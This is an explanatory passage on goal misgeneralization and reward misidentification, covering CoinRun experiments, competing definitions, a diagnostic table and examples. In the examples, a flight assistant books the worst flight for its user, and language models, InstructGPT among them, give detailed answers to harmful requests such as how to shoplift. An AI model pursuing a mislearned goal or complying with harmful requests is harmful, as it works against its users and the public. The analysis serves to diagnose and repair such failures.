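Armstrong and colleagues asked a person to settle the ambiguity instead. Their algorithm, ACE, collected images from 50 new CoinRun levels without receiving any rewards and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one example image for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the policy got 71.7 percent of the coins, compared with 65.4 percent after training on the average of the two rewards, which required no human choice. The algorithm is proprietary and the test covers one game, so the result is hard to check.

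The order of training may also matter. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when two successive training goals share a feature, the policy values that feature more and the second goal's other feature less. If this applies to CoinRun, a second stage of training with the coin moved should make the policy value the coin more, because both stages share the coin.

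### Where authors use the terms differently

Tien and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" only when the true reward is present throughout training, and use "causal confusion" and "reward misidentification" for learned rewards. Chen and colleagues define "reward confusion" as causal confusion during reward learning. They treat goal misgeneralization as one possible result of causal confusion, and failure to pursue any goal as another.

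Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" most broadly. Their definition covers any learning method, so it includes image classifiers, and it requires only correct training feedback, a model capable of the intended task in the new setting, and behaviour that fits some other goal. In one of their examples, an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Both times she took an expensive non-stop night flight, and every alternative had a stop. She dislikes high prices and night flights, but she dislikes stops more. The assistant correctly learns that she avoids stops. It also infers that she likes high prices and night flights, because this fits both choices too, and so it later books the worst flight on offer.

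Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the record of Alice's choices was correct. Tien and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more narrowly, and by their definition this is a misidentified reward, because the assistant never had access to her true preferences. Her two choices fit several rewards, but the reward is not strictly unidentifiable, because records of more varied choices would rule out the wrong ones.

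Calling a behaviour goal misgeneralization also assumes that the true reward is clear in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. This is a failure only if the designers cared about the shape and not the colour, and the training reward did not specify which mattered.

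### A diagnostic procedure

These questions can identify the repair even when researchers disagree about the name.

| Question | Answer | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the true reward available in training? | Yes | Goal misgeneralization, if the policy is still competent | Train where the goal and the spurious feature come apart |
| | No | A wrong learned reward, or poor training on it | Score the good and bad behaviour with the learned reward |
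| Does the learned reward score the bad behaviour above the good? | Yes | A misidentified reward | Correct the reward before training the policy further |
| | No | Poor optimisation, or a policy that generalised badly | Train longer, or in more varied situations |
| Would more data of the same kind settle the matter? | Yes | Causal confusion from limited data | Collect more, or choose more informative comparisons |
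| | No | Unidentifiability, or a learner that cannot detect the true cause | Collect a different kind of data, or improve the inputs |

The scoring question comes from the test for reward misidentification that Tien and colleagues used. To find out whether more data would help, engineers can look for recordings in which the suspected feature occurs without the true cause, or the true cause without the feature. If there are none and the collection method will not produce any, more of the same data cannot help. If there are many and the model still fails as the dataset grows, the problem may be its inputs or architecture.

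Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward when each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. They suggest collecting data from several environments because most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within a single one. In CoinRun, this would mean using levels with the coin in different places.

### A cloned policy

A cloned policy has no explicit reward, so the table does not apply to it directly. Suppose a policy cloned from an expert CoinRun player runs past a coin in the middle of a level. This could count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, since the expert's actions were correct and the clone is competent. It does not count under a definition that requires training with a correct reward. The brake-lamp car fits neither definition well, because a car that never brakes is not competently pursuing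 another goal.

Engineers can still adapt the scoring question by comparing the bad policy with a good one on held-out recordings. They may be able to get the good policy by hiding the suspected feature, as in the covered-dashboard example.

If the bad policy predicts better than the good one, as the lamp-copying policy did with 95 percent against 90, more recordings of the same kind will not help. The engineers need to change the inputs, query the expert or let the policy practise. If the two policies predict equally well, as they would if the coin were always at the end, the engineers cannot use the recordings to tell them apart, and the expert needs to demonstrate levels with the coin elsewhere. If the bad policy predicts worse but training produced it anyway, the likely causes are too few demonstrations or poor optimisation.

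### A language model with a flawed reward

A language model can have a flawed reward and also generalise badly. Suppose its reward model gives higher scores to detailed answers, and reinforcement learning used only harmless questions. After release, the language model gives detailed answers to 100 harmful requests. The engineers use the reward model to score each answer against a refusal. The harmful answer scores higher in 60 cases and the refusal scores higher in 40.

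In the 60 cases, the reward model is wrong, and the engineers should correct it with new comparisons. If the original comparisons included no harmful requests, more of the same kind would not help. In the other 40 cases, the reward model ranks the answers correctly, but the language model never trained on such requests, so the engineers should add them to its training. They should correct the reward model first, because training on all 100 requests straight away would make the 60 harmful answers more likely.

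Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so an informative answer was nearly always right. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so the reward may have favoured the harmful answer. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. Scoring the advice and a refusal with the original reward model would help to show whether the reward favoured the advice.
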